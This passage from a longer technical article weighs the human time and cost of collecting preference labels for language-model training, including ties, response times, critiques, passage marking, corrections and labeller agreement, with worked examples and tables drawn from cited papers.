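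The relation requires an average time for each pair, but preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so a model has to predict the average. If the prediction is 10% too high, the estimated preference comes out 9% too low. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) introduces a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that is much less sensitive to such errors. It starts from a rough estimate of the preference based on choices alone, then corrects it using the difference between the actual and predicted times. If the predicted time is 10% too high and the rough estimate is 20% too high, the final estimate is off by less than 2%. The method beat learning from choices alone on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task with images.

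The theory also shows where the gain comes from. The last column of this table is derived by applying the error formulas of Sawarni and colleagues to one pair that many people judge.

| Gap | Picks of the better answer | Decision time, relative to an equal pair | Choices without times that match one choice with its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 95% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 1.8 |
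| 4 | 98% | 48% | 6.8 |

Response time adds the most information when nearly everyone agrees on a pair, and none when the pair is equal. It can therefore show how much better a clear winner is, but it can't replace a tie option for close pairs.

The gains in the table also assume that slow answers mean weak preferences. In real projects they often mean something else:

- **More reading.** Sawarni and colleagues note that the time before the decision starts may depend on the text. In the invented example above, deciding times differ by about 5 seconds, and a pair that takes 10% longer to read adds 7.
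- **A more careful person.** Someone with a larger a waits for more evidence. If a falls from 1 to 0.5 while the drift stays at 1, the average decision time falls by 70%, and the share of correct choices falls from 88% to 73%. A fast answer from a labeller on piece rates may show haste instead of a strong preference.
- **Checking facts.** A labeller may spend five minutes confirming that one answer contains a dangerous mistake. The preference is then very strong, although the answer was slow.
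- **A break.** Without an activity log, a phone call looks like indecision.

ResponseRank compares response times only within groups, such as one person's labels, which keeps a careful person's slowness from looking like indecision. Grouping by person doesn't correct for reading time, so text projects should also compare only items of similar length or time the first reading separately. Before using response times, projects should check that labellers contradict themselves more often on items they judged slowly. If they don't, the times probably measure something other than preference.

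### How training picks up the wrong features

People tend to prefer accurate, clear answers, which in a typical dataset may also be longer or more confident. A model can score well in training by favouring length, then go wrong on long answers that are bad. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens with DPO. The paper defines a spurious feature as one that correlates with quality in the training data but isn't part of what makes an answer good.

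Their analysis covers a simplified model that scores an answer by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. It also assumes that the scores of two answers stay close together. With one feature for quality (q) and one for length (l), training settles where

Sqq × wq + Sql × wl = k × mq

Sql × wq + Sll × wl = k × ml

Here wq and wl are the weights, and mq and ml are the average amounts by which the winner exceeds the loser in quality and length. Sqq and Sll are the average squared differences in quality and length between the two answers, Sql is the average product of these differences, and k is a constant.

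Suppose Sqq, Sll and k are all 1, Sql is 0.5, and winners exceed losers by 0.2 on both quality and length. Both weights are then 0.13, so the model's score depends as much on length as on quality. If quality were the only feature, its weight would be 0.20.

Length can receive a weight for two reasons. Winners may be longer on average, which raises the weight from the first training step. Length also tends to rise with quality, so training can confuse their effects even if winners and losers have the same average length. In this example, setting ml to zero would give length a weight of −0.13, so the model would penalize length. The weight is zero only if ml is exactly 0.1, the value predicted by the correlation between length and quality.

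More labels of the same kind don't help, because the equations contain only averages, which a larger sample estimates more precisely but doesn't change. To test this, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data, then tested it on data with the link between the spurious features and quality reversed. Accuracy on the reversed data stayed at about 25% as the training set grew 64-fold, from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

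The one important exception is when people choose exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts, only quality affects their choices, and the model can measure quality perfectly. The two effects then cancel, and length gets no weight in the long run. Real projects are unlikely to meet all three conditions. For instance, a model that can't check whether a medical answer is correct may use a confident tone as a substitute. The result is a good reason to expect problems, but their size depends on the data.

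### Ties with random winners

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers and picks the winner of each at random. It trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO and needs no new formula.

Suppose the model scores a long answer 0.8 higher than an equally good short one. As with the wool answers, which had the same gap, a label that contradicts the scores changes them more than twice as much as one that agrees with them. The two labels are equally likely here, so on average training shrinks the gap until it reaches zero. Since the answers are equally good, the model can close the gap only by giving less weight to length.

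Ties increase Sll but leave Sqq and Sql unchanged. The table repeats the example with ties whose squared length differences average 5 instead of 1.

| Share of ties in training | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Moya and colleagues then tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The model chose between two invented hotels. Which hotel was better depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. In training, seven irrelevant details, including the street number and the size of the lobby, almost always favoured the better hotel too. The model trained on 5,000 strict comparisons, either alone or with enough ties added to make up 30% of the data.

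| Ties added | Accuracy with the link intact | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ties with large differences in irrelevant details | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Ties where irrelevant details still follow quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the 10-point difference between them on the reversed test. In a separate series of runs, a 10% share of ties, or about 560, raised accuracy on that test from 64.1% to 75.5%. A 50% share raised it to 86.4%, so the first 560 or so ties produced about half of the gain.

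The ties help only when the link between quality and the irrelevant details changes. Accuracy on test data similar to the training set stayed almost the same, so a developer who tests only on such data could conclude that the ties were useless.

This may also explain why ties made plain DPO worse in the translation experiments. The winner of each tie there was the translation with the slightly higher automatic score, so the labels weren't random and could have reinforced the metric's biases. The researchers also didn't choose those ties to differ in irrelevant features, and they measured translation quality, not how well the model performed when the data changed.

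All of the tie-training experiments used artificial data in which the features that mattered were specified in a program, so nobody had to decide whether two real answers were equally good.

### Getting by with fewer ties

Training on a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore train a model on strict comparisons first, then keep the ties on which it is most wrong. They compare two ways to find these ties. The more elaborate one estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The simpler one keeps the ties with the largest gap, m, between the scores of the two answers.

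Under these assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the gap, so a tie with a gap of 4 should be about 13 times as beneficial as one with a gap of 0.8. The simple rule performed about as well as the elaborate one on the hotel task and better on a second task.

The hotel task was harder than before, and without ties the same small Llama model scored only 30.5% on reversed data. The second task used real chatbot answers from a safety dataset. The safe answer always won, and a program inserted blue diamond emojis into the answers, usually more into the safe one. Both tasks had 5,000 strict comparisons and a pool of 2,000 ties.

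| Accuracy on reversed data | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ties picked at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 ties with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 ties | 95.3% | 75.5% |

On hotels, training with 300 selected ties worked better than training with 750 random ones. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, also gained from selection, though the researchers ran that test only once. But on emojis, training with all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on ordinary data from 96.1% to 92.6%.

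Selection saves computing time, but it saves human time only if it happens before people check the ties. In these experiments, the pool already consisted of ties. A project could instead score unchecked pairs and send labellers only those with large score gaps. But when a good model gives two answers very different scores, one is often better, so labellers would reject many of these pairs as not tied. The project would still pay for checking them.

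### What a tie costs

All four papers report benefits from ties, but none measured the human time needed to collect them. In the two tie-training papers, programs made the ties. In the first hotel task, a program looked for hotels with nearly equal quality scores, which it could calculate exactly. In *Selective Tie Learning*, a program took the winning answer and changed only the irrelevant details, or removed the emojis. Of the two papers from 2024, one used automatic scores and the other used AI labellers, because ties labelled by people were scarce and expensive to collect.

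The price depends on what "equal" means. It could be a quick report that the labeller sees no difference, or a careful finding that two answers differ but are equally good. Suppose a project has 5,000 strict comparisons that took one minute each, or 83 hours, and wants 560 ties. (The times and rejection rate here are invented.)

| Kind of tie | How the project gets it | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|
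| Quick | Labellers press "equal" during ordinary comparisons, and the project keeps ties that it used to discard | 0 |
| Careful | Three people spend five minutes each on a pair, and half the pairs turn out not to be ties | 280 |

The ties add 11% to the number of labels in both cases, but the careful ties more than quadruple the hours the project takes. If selection reduced the number of ties needed from 560 to 224, the same proportional reduction as from 750 to 300 on hotels, the careful ties would still take 112 hours, more than all the strict comparisons together.

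Quick ties are attractive, but they can go wrong in two ways. The first is that a labeller may press "equal" at random, which does limited damage. In the simplified model, random ties on ordinary pairs shrink all the weights by the same proportion, so the model learns the same preferences more weakly.

Ties that come from missed mistakes are worse. A labeller who skims past the word "hot" may call the two wool answers equal. Training on that tie, with a winner picked at random, would teach the model that hot and cold water are equally good for wool. The same would happen with every kind of mistake that labellers tend to overlook, and those are often the ones that matter most.

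Labellers who call ties quickly may also call them on the wrong pairs. If length sways them, they will pick the longer of two equally good answers instead of calling a tie. The pairs they do call equal will tend to have similar lengths, and these ties do little to stop a model from favouring length.

Moya and colleagues suggest making careful ties by changing an answer's style, formatting or length while keeping its content. A labeller then has to check only whether the edits changed the quality, which should be faster than weighing two unrelated answers. This method works for features that someone has thought of in advance. Ties between unrelated answers can also correct for features that nobody has listed, but they are harder to verify.

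For now, it makes sense to offer an "equal" option and keep the ties, but not to train on all of them with random winners. Splitting the option into "I see no difference" and "different but equally good" would separate the two kinds of tie with little extra work. A tie-aware formula can use both kinds, but training on ties should use only pairs that have passed a check for hidden mistakes.

### An experiment that would price ties

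To measure what is lost by allowing ties, researchers would need pairs whose true quality they know. They could start with good answers and have editors make two versions of each. One version would change only length or style, and the other would also contain a small but serious mistake, such as a wrong dose or the hot water in the wool example. Pairing each version with the original would give some true ties and some pairs that only look equal.

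The same labellers would then judge different pairs in three ways, in random order:

1. They choose the better answer, with no tie allowed.
2. They choose the better answer or press "equal".
3. They list the important differences and check the facts before they choose or declare a tie.

The researchers would record the full time for each label, the share of true ties that people recognised, and the share of flawed pairs that they wrongly called equal. About 200 flawed pairs for each method would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% rate of false ties from a 20% rate, though the study would need more if each person judged many pairs. The time per usable tie is the total time spent on candidates, including those that people rejected, divided by the number of ties that passed.

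The last step would be to train the same model on the labels from each method, with equal human hours instead of equal numbers of labels, and to test it on data where length and style no longer correlate with quality. Another copy of the model should be trained on labels from ordinary strict comparisons alone, using the same number of hours. If a careful tie takes 30 minutes, as in the invented example, it has to improve the model more than 30 one-minute comparisons would. It might well do so on the reversed tests above, since extra comparisons brought no improvement there. On ordinary test data, the comparisons would probably help more.

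## Asking for critiques, marked passages and edits

A critique contains more information than a comparison but takes longer to give, so annotators produce fewer critiques in the same number of hours. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected both from the same people. For each Reddit post, one worker picked the better of two summaries, described the most important flaw in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The reported averages were 61.5 seconds for the comparison, 182.5 for the written feedback and 195.5 for the ideal summary.

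| Label | Time | Labels in 100 hours | Improvement needed per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 61.5 s | 5,854 | 1 |
| Written feedback | 182.5 s | 1,973 | 3.0 |
| Ideal summary | 195.5 s | 1,841 | 3.2 |

A critique therefore has to improve the model about three times as much as a comparison to be worth the time. This ratio is specific to the task. The same worker did all three jobs for a post and could read it once, so a project that collected only critiques would probably need longer for each. The summaries were also very short, at most 48 tokens for the ideal one, so writing a whole summary took only 13 seconds longer than describing a flaw. The gap would be much wider with long answers.

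### The break-even sum

Let tc be the time for a comparison and tk the time for a critique. A critique that replaces a comparison breaks even when

gain per critique / gain per comparison = tk / tc

If the labeller adds a critique to a comparison and this takes e extra seconds, the two together break even when

gain from both / gain from the comparison alone = (tc + e) / tc

The second threshold can be much lower, because the labeller has already done the reading.

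Both sums assume that every label adds the same amount, but the first thousand labels usually improve a model more than the tenth thousand. Suppose each doubling of the comparisons adds 2 percentage points to a model's accuracy (an invented figure). Having 5,854 comparisons instead of 1,973 then adds about 3.1 points. To match that gain, training on 1,973 critiques would have to beat training on 1,973 comparisons by the same amount. Critiques become more attractive as each further comparison helps less.

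To show that richer labels save human effort, researchers need to measure how long the extra work takes. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, had a program compare clips of simulated robots and mark the moments that mattered most to each choice. When the simulated labeller made no mistakes, the marks clearly sped up learning for one of three robots. They also helped in several tests with simulated mistakes. Karalus concludes that people would need to interact less in total and acknowledges that marking takes more mental effort, but the study didn't time people doing it. If marking doubled the time per comparison, it would save time only if it more than halved the number of comparisons needed.

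### How much the critiques added

Scheurer and colleagues also trained models on their labels. To use a critique, they had a language model rewrite the flawed summary five times, picked the rewrite that best followed the critique, and trained GPT-3 to produce it. To use the comparisons, they trained a reward model and had it choose the best of 64 summaries. People then compared the results with human-written summaries. The hours in the table are the reported times per post multiplied by 5,000.

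| Labels used | Hours | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3 trained on another model's first attempts) | 0 | 27.3% |
| Ideal summaries | 272 | 28.9% |
| Critiques | 253 | 31.3% |
| Critiques and comparisons | 339 | 50.8% |

Using critiques improved the score by 4 points over training with no human labels, with a standard error of about 2.4. The critiques' lead over the ideal summaries is too small to distinguish from chance. Comparisons alone, which took about 85 hours, produced better summaries than critiques alone. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the comparison method generated 64 summaries for every one it kept, while the critique-trained model wrote only one. Using both gave the best result, so the critiques added something that the comparisons lacked.

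In a further test, little of the improvement in the rewrites depended on people. Evaluators preferred the language model's rewritten summaries 59.4% of the time when it had no critique and 63.9% of the time when it had one. Picking the best of five rewrites raised the latter figure to 69.1%. Even those selected rewrites addressed the critique's main point only 57.4% of the time, which means much of the workers' writing never reached the training data.

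These models were from the GPT-3 family. Current models follow instructions far more reliably and should make better use of critiques, but they are also better at improving a text without them. A project that wants to measure how much its critiques help should therefore include a control in which the model revises its answers without human help. Otherwise, it may credit its labellers with improvements the model could have made alone.

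### Marking passages while reading

Two years later, CH-Wang and colleagues reported that detailed feedback added far less time. Their labellers took 455 seconds to mark the good and bad passages in two answers, tick reasons and choose the better answer. A plain comparison took 419 seconds, so the detailed feedback added 36 seconds, or 9%.

The contrast with Scheurer's study is partly due to the different tasks. Scheurer's workers wrote sentences about a summary that was not in the pair they compared, so the critique was largely a new task. CH-Wang's labellers marked the same two answers they were about to choose between. Anyone who reads two answers closely enough to choose between them notices many of their faults anyway, and marking adds the work of recording them.

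The percentage increase also depends on the length of the text. The same 36 seconds would add 59% to a 61.5-second comparison of short summaries.

However, it is hard to believe that marking added only 36 seconds. Labellers marked about 10 passages per pair and ticked about 40 boxes to explain them, which would leave less than four seconds to select each passage and tick nearly four boxes. The paper describes only one procedure, in which labellers marked passages before choosing between the answers, and mentions no separate group that only compared answers. The 419 seconds may come from different items or people, or marking may have replaced some of the thinking that a comparison requires. If each passage really added 15 seconds, the increase would be about 37%. A fair test would randomly assign pairs to labellers with and without the marking tools.

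### Nine times faster per pair

CH-Wang and colleagues also calculate that marking is more than nine times faster per training pair. A plain comparison yields one pair in 419 seconds. Marking adds another pair for each disliked passage that the language model rewrites, so it yields an average of 10.4 pairs in 455 seconds, or one every 44 seconds.

They warn against simply counting pairs, since some kinds may be less useful than others, and their own results support this. The table shows Elo ratings for models trained on each kind of pair, based on how four people judged the models' answers. The last column gives the 95% interval for the difference from the best model.

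| Training pairs | Number | Elo | Difference from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, one preferred | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Only the first disliked passage rewritten | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| All disliked passages rewritten at once | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| One passage at a time, random sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| One passage at a time, all pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | |

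Increasing the number of step-by-step pairs from 277 to 1,303 raised the score by 14 points, which corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons and is well within the margin of error. Nearly all the benefit came from the kind of pair, so the ninefold figure provides almost no evidence of how much human time the method saves.

Marking compares more favourably with ordinary preference pairs. The best model scored 169 points higher than the one trained on plain comparisons, enough to win about 73% of the time, though the interval is wide, from a 51% win rate to 81%. An AI judge that compared many more answers found a clearer gap of 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291.

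A gain of this size would easily justify marking if it really adds 9% to the time, and probably even if it adds 37%. But the experiment has no control in which the model rewrites its answers without human marks, and in Scheurer's study most of the improvement from rewriting needed no human feedback. The 169 points therefore measure the combined effect of marks and rewriting. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the work, such as marking only the one or two most important passages or dropping the reasons. The result for the random sample makes the first option look promising.

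### Explaining a choice aloud

Speaking is quicker than typing, but collecting spoken reasons can take much longer than making the judgment they explain. He and colleagues asked 32 trained labellers to compare chatbot answers. The labellers then watched a replay of what they had done on screen and talked through their reasoning.

| Task | Judgment | Spoken reasons | Total, relative to the judgment |
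|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more harmless | 56.2 s | 308.5 s | 6.5 times |
| Which answer is more helpful | 57.4 s | 275.3 s | 5.8 times |

Giving reasons took so long because it required a second session on the same item, with separate sections on the conversation, the answers and the decision. A one-sentence reason given while choosing would take much less time. It might also be more faithful, since people who explain a choice afterwards may partly rationalise it.

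He and colleagues used the labels to predict how each person would judge new pairs. They put a few of the person's earlier judgments into the prompt of an existing model rather than training one. Adding the reasons raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness.

Whether that is worth five minutes of talking depends on how many plain judgments the project already has. Averaged over all versions of the prompt, going from one example to four raised accuracy by 5.6 points on harmlessness and 2.8 on helpfulness, and the three extra judgments take less than three minutes. Going from four examples to eight added almost nothing, so reasons become worth considering once a project has four examples, although giving reasons for all four takes around 20 minutes.

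Even then, the benefit was modest. On average across the prompts, the predictions were no more accurate on harmlessness than always guessing the person's most frequent answer, and not significantly more accurate on helpfulness. Reasons may be more useful in training, where one explanation can influence how a model judges many new answers.

### Editing an answer, or correcting it as it grows

An edit gives the model a better answer to learn from, but editing a long text is slow. The labelling tool *onPanda* shortens the work by having the labeller correct only the first mistake. In answer B about the wool jumper, the labeller would click on "hot" and choose "cold" from the model's 20 most likely alternatives or type it. The tool then deletes everything after that word, and the model continues from the corrected text. The labeller reads on and repeats this until the answer is good enough.

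One mistake often leads to others, so fixing the first can make several later edits unnecessary. But good text after the mistake disappears too. An ordinary edit would preserve B's tip about keeping the jumper away from radiators, but the model might not write it again.

The tool's developers had three labellers work on 21 requests for image descriptions. Each labeller used all three methods, on different requests and in rotating order. When ranking, they put four answers in order and recorded whether the best one was good enough to train on.

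| Method | Median time | Mean time | Acceptable answers | Mean time per acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank four answers | 336 s | 684 s | 11 of 21 | 1,307 s |
| Edit one answer | 681 s | 711 s | 21 of 21 | 711 s |
| Correct and continue | 330 s | 516 s | 21 of 21 | 516 s |

The developers emphasise that correction cut the median time by 52% compared with editing. The mean time, which determines the bill, fell by only 27%. Ranking was as fast as correction by the median but much slower by the mean, because four long answers to a hard request take a long time to read. It also left almost half the requests without an acceptable answer. Ranking was therefore the most expensive of the three methods for a project that needs model answers to imitate.

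The corrected answers seem at least as good as the edited ones. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, preferred them in 66.7% of comparisons with the other two methods' answers, compared with 54.8% for edited answers and 28.6% for top-ranked ones. Human evaluators chose the corrected answer over the edited one 54.8% of the time, which is close to even for so few requests.

Corrected answers also stayed closer to the model's own writing. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, was 36% higher for edited answers than for the model's usual output and less than 1% higher for corrected ones. The developers expect this to make corrected answers better training material, but they have not yet tested this by training a model. The methods ran on different software, so the interface may explain some of the difference in time.

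Larger-scale use is a better guide for budgeting. Over 25,596 sessions with images, the median time was 1.65 minutes, partly because about half the answers needed no correction. Dividing the total hours by the number of sessions gives an average of 8.3 minutes, five times the median. In 105,143 sessions with audio, the median was 1.93 minutes and the average was 10.8 minutes. The method depends on mistakes being rare, and its advantage shrinks when a labeller has to stop at every sentence.

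### Critiques on part of the data

A project doesn't have to collect a critique with every label. If labellers explain a share p of their comparisons, the average time per label is tc + p × e, so explaining a fifth of them adds a fifth as much time as explaining them all.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. Ordinary training rewards only the final choice, and with two options a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. The team used 60,000 labelled pairs, and 12,000 of these, from the HelpSteer3 data, had human critiques. A helper model learned from those critiques to list the points a good critique should cover. It then listed points for the other 48,000 pairs too, and the reward model earned extra reward when it chose correctly and its critique covered the points.

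The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of reward models, for two starting models. The middle rows show earlier methods that turn human critiques into a single score.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 preference labels, no critiques | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RC-GRPO: only the 12,000 pairs with critiques | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF: all pairs, critiques on 12,000 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
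| EnGRICH: all pairs, critiques on 12,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The same 12,000 critiques added about 3 points with one training method and almost nothing with another. The labour was identical, so a critique can't equal a fixed number of comparisons across training methods. When Li and colleagues applied the extra training only to the pairs with human critiques, the Gemma model's average fell to 67.4%, the same as with no critiques. The benefit came from extending the human critiques to pairs without them.

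Qwen3.7-Max, a strong AI model, converted the human critiques into the first checklists, so some of the gain may come from the model's knowledge rather than the critiques. A version with AI-written critiques would help separate the two.

*EnGRICH* doesn't report labelling times, but the times for helpfulness in He's study give a rough estimate. At 57.4 seconds each, 60,000 comparisons take 957 hours. At 275.3 seconds each, explanations for 12,000 of them take another 918 hours, and explanations for all 60,000 would take 4,588. So critiques on a fifth of the data roughly double the total time. To be worth the extra time, they have to help more than another 57,600 comparisons would, which the experiment did not test.

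Fewer critiques may be enough. Li and colleagues also tried 0, 3,000 and 6,000 critiques while keeping all 60,000 preference labels. Performance rose with each increase, so even 3,000 critiques helped. At the times above, 3,000 explanations would add 229 hours, or 24%, to the time needed for the comparisons alone. A project could start with 3,000 and collect more only if they improve performance more than spending the same hours on comparisons would.

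### Where the eight-dollar critique comes from

Researchers who generate critiques with AI often cite the price of human critiques as a reason. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the average price of a human critique at $8, about 28 times the $0.29 price of each of their AI-made samples.

The $8 figure comes from a footnote in *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a model that writes critiques. It is the price per example that one company, RWS Moravia, quoted for a demanding job, not an average. A reviewer received a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, then described the candidate's errors by type, and the process included quality checks. Wang and colleagues later removed some examples and kept 1,317, so each usable one cost them more than $8 if they paid the quoted price for all of them.

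Figures from other projects are much lower. For *MINT* (2023), a test of how models use tools and feedback over several turns, people took 96 seconds on average to write feedback on one turn, which comes to $0.90 at the average US private-sector wage of $33.82 an hour. *CriticEval* (2024), an earlier benchmark from Lan and some of the same colleagues, had people revise critiques drafted by GPT-4. About 400 samples took 53.34 hours and cost $303.53 in wages, or $0.76 each.

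| Source | Human time per critique | Hourly pay | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shepherd* | not stated | not stated | $8.00 |
| *MINT* | 96 s | $33.82 | $0.90 |
| *CriticEval* | 480 s | $5.69 | $0.76 |

A critique for *CriticEval* took five times as long as one for *MINT* and still cost less, because the hourly pay was about a sixth as high. The *MINT* and *CriticEval* prices cover only labour, while a company's quote normally includes management and profit. Compared with these two prices, the AI-made samples are about three times cheaper, rather than 28 times. The $8 would pay for 24 minutes of work at $20 an hour, far longer than any measured critique time in these studies.

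## Counting errors and disagreement in the cost

A project's discard rate counts only the bad labels the project catches. The bad labels it misses go into training, where they cancel out some of the good ones, so training needs more labels to reach the same result. Under a few assumptions, the rate at which two labellers agree is enough to work out how many more.

### Why labellers disagree

Labellers can disagree because one made an error, such as skimming past "hot" in the answer about washing wool. They can also differ in taste, since one may prefer short answers and another detailed ones. Or the task may be unclear. If a user asks how to remove a wine stain without naming the fabric, one labeller may imagine wool and another cotton.

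Errors, unclear tasks and differences in taste look the same in the data, because each appears as one person picking A and another picking B. More care reduces errors and better instructions fix an unclear task, but neither should change anyone's taste.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In one, MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Labellers preferred different answers in about 39% of the pairs, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In a sample of these, the researchers attributed 38% to length, 20% to format, 20% to prompts with several reasonable readings and 14% to mistakes in the answers, though one pair could have several causes. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than labellers' errors.

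The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and none of their ten categories covers a labeller who misread or misclicked. If a labeller makes either mistake on a pair whose answers differ in length, it will look like a preference for long or short answers.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) suggests that some apparent disagreement between labellers is error. Four people labelled how pairs of sentences relate, explained their labels, and later checked their own explanations and each other's. Fewer items had several valid labels after people checked their own work, and fewer still after they checked their colleagues'. However, colleagues may also have rejected some unusual but valid readings.

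### Telling the causes apart

A project can separate the causes of error and disagreement by showing people the same pair twice, adding pairs with known answers, and having several people judge the same pair.

| Cause | Same person, same pair again | Different people | Pairs with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Answer often changes | Disagree | Some wrong |
| Mistake that everyone makes | Answer stays the same | Agree | Many wrong |
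| Taste | Answer stays the same | Disagree | Right |
| Unclear task | Either | Disagree until someone clarifies the task | Right, if the test pairs are clear |

People often change their choices when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Their slight preferences were less stable than their strong ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which labellers contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. If that rate also held for choices between two answers, two people with identical tastes would agree only 75% of the time. Much of the disagreement between people may therefore come from each person's own inconsistency.

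Questions with known answers can reveal a mistake that a labeller makes every time, which repeating a question can't. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) discusses using such questions to encourage labellers to take care. However, pairs whose answer is certain are usually easy, so the error rate measured on them will probably be too low for the rest of the data.

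Once several people have judged each item, Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical method can estimate each person's error rate and the most likely correct answers together. Xu and Jurgens point out that such methods assume every item has one true label, so they treat a person with unusual tastes as unreliable. That can be a serious mistake. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the disagreement came from stable differences between labellers rather than from ambiguous items.

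### Percent agreement and kappa

Two people who flip coins will agree on half of all strict comparisons. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals c. In Cohen's kappa, the usual version for two labellers, c is calculated from how often each labeller uses each label, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains.

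Suppose two labellers agree on 70% of pairs, so the observed agreement a is 0.7. If each picks the first answer half the time, the agreement expected by chance, c, is 0.5 and kappa is 0.40. If each picks it 80% of the time, c is 0.68 and kappa is only 0.06. Showing the answers in random order keeps the picks close to half and half, so kappa is close to 2a − 1.

Ties make percent agreement ambiguous. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate course compare pairs of answers, with "no preference" allowed. Two labellers gave the same label on 59% of pairs. Agreement rises to 81% if it includes pairs where only one of them had no preference. About a fifth of all labels were ties, which implies that when both people named a winner, they chose the same one about 73% of the time.

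All three percentages describe the same labels. The gap was even wider in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where two people agreed exactly on 44% of comparisons and did not contradict each other on 90%. A published agreement rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they counted ties.

### From agreement to a price

Suppose a project wants to know whether short answers are better than long ones, and error-free labels would favour the short answer in a share 1/2 + s of pairs. If each label has a probability e of pointing the wrong way, the share that the project sees is

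(1 − e)(1/2 + s) + e(1/2 − s) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)s

An error rate of e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e. When the contest is close, errors hardly change the random variation in the labels. The number of labels needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so each label carries only (1 − 2e)² as much information as an error-free one.

Theory gives the same factor for training. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved an upper bound on the error of a model trained with a version of DPO that corrects for randomly flipped labels. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so matching the bound for error-free labels takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

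A project rarely knows e, but it can measure agreement. Two equally noisy, independent labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = (1 − e)² + e²

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

The right-hand side of the last line is the information factor, so the project doesn't need to know any correct answers.

| Error rate | Agreement | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 1.2 times as many |
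| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 0.16 | 6.3 times |

One unit is the information in an error-free label, and its price is the cost of one person's label divided by 2a − 1. The next table compares two hypothetical types of label at $20 an hour.

| | Quick form | Slow form |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling time | 60 s | 90 s |
| Agreement | 70% | 85% |
| Units per label | 0.40 | 0.70 |
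| Units per minute | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Wage cost per unit | $0.83 | $0.71 |

The slow form takes 50% longer but is 14% cheaper per unit. It would break even at 80% agreement.

The same calculation changes the assessment of FARPLS, the interface for comparing robot videos. Its users took 39% longer than people with a plain interface but were more consistent. If all the inconsistency came from random slips, each FARPLS label carried 34% more information (0.78 against 0.58). The extra information therefore nearly made up for the extra time, and the plain interface yielded slightly more information per hour.

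A pilot can detect a large difference in value, but not one as small as 14%. If two people judge 100 pairs and agree on 70% of them, that rate is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, so the information factor could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.58. Reliably telling the two invented forms apart would take about 1,900 such pairs for each form.

### When the sum misleads

The calculation treats every disagreement as an error and assumes that errors are random and independent. If two labellers always pick the longer answer, they agree perfectly and the formula gives their labels a value of 1. But if the longer answer is worse in 40% of pairs, their true error rate is 40% and the value of their labels is 0.04.

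Labellers also differ in skill. If one is wrong 5% of the time and another 35%, they agree on 63.5% of pairs, which gives 0.27. In fact, the careful person's labels are worth 0.81 and the other's 0.09. A third labeller makes it possible to tell who is who. Writing k₁₂ for the value of 2a − 1 between labellers 1 and 2, and so on, the first person's labels are worth

k₁₂ × k₁₃ / k₂₃

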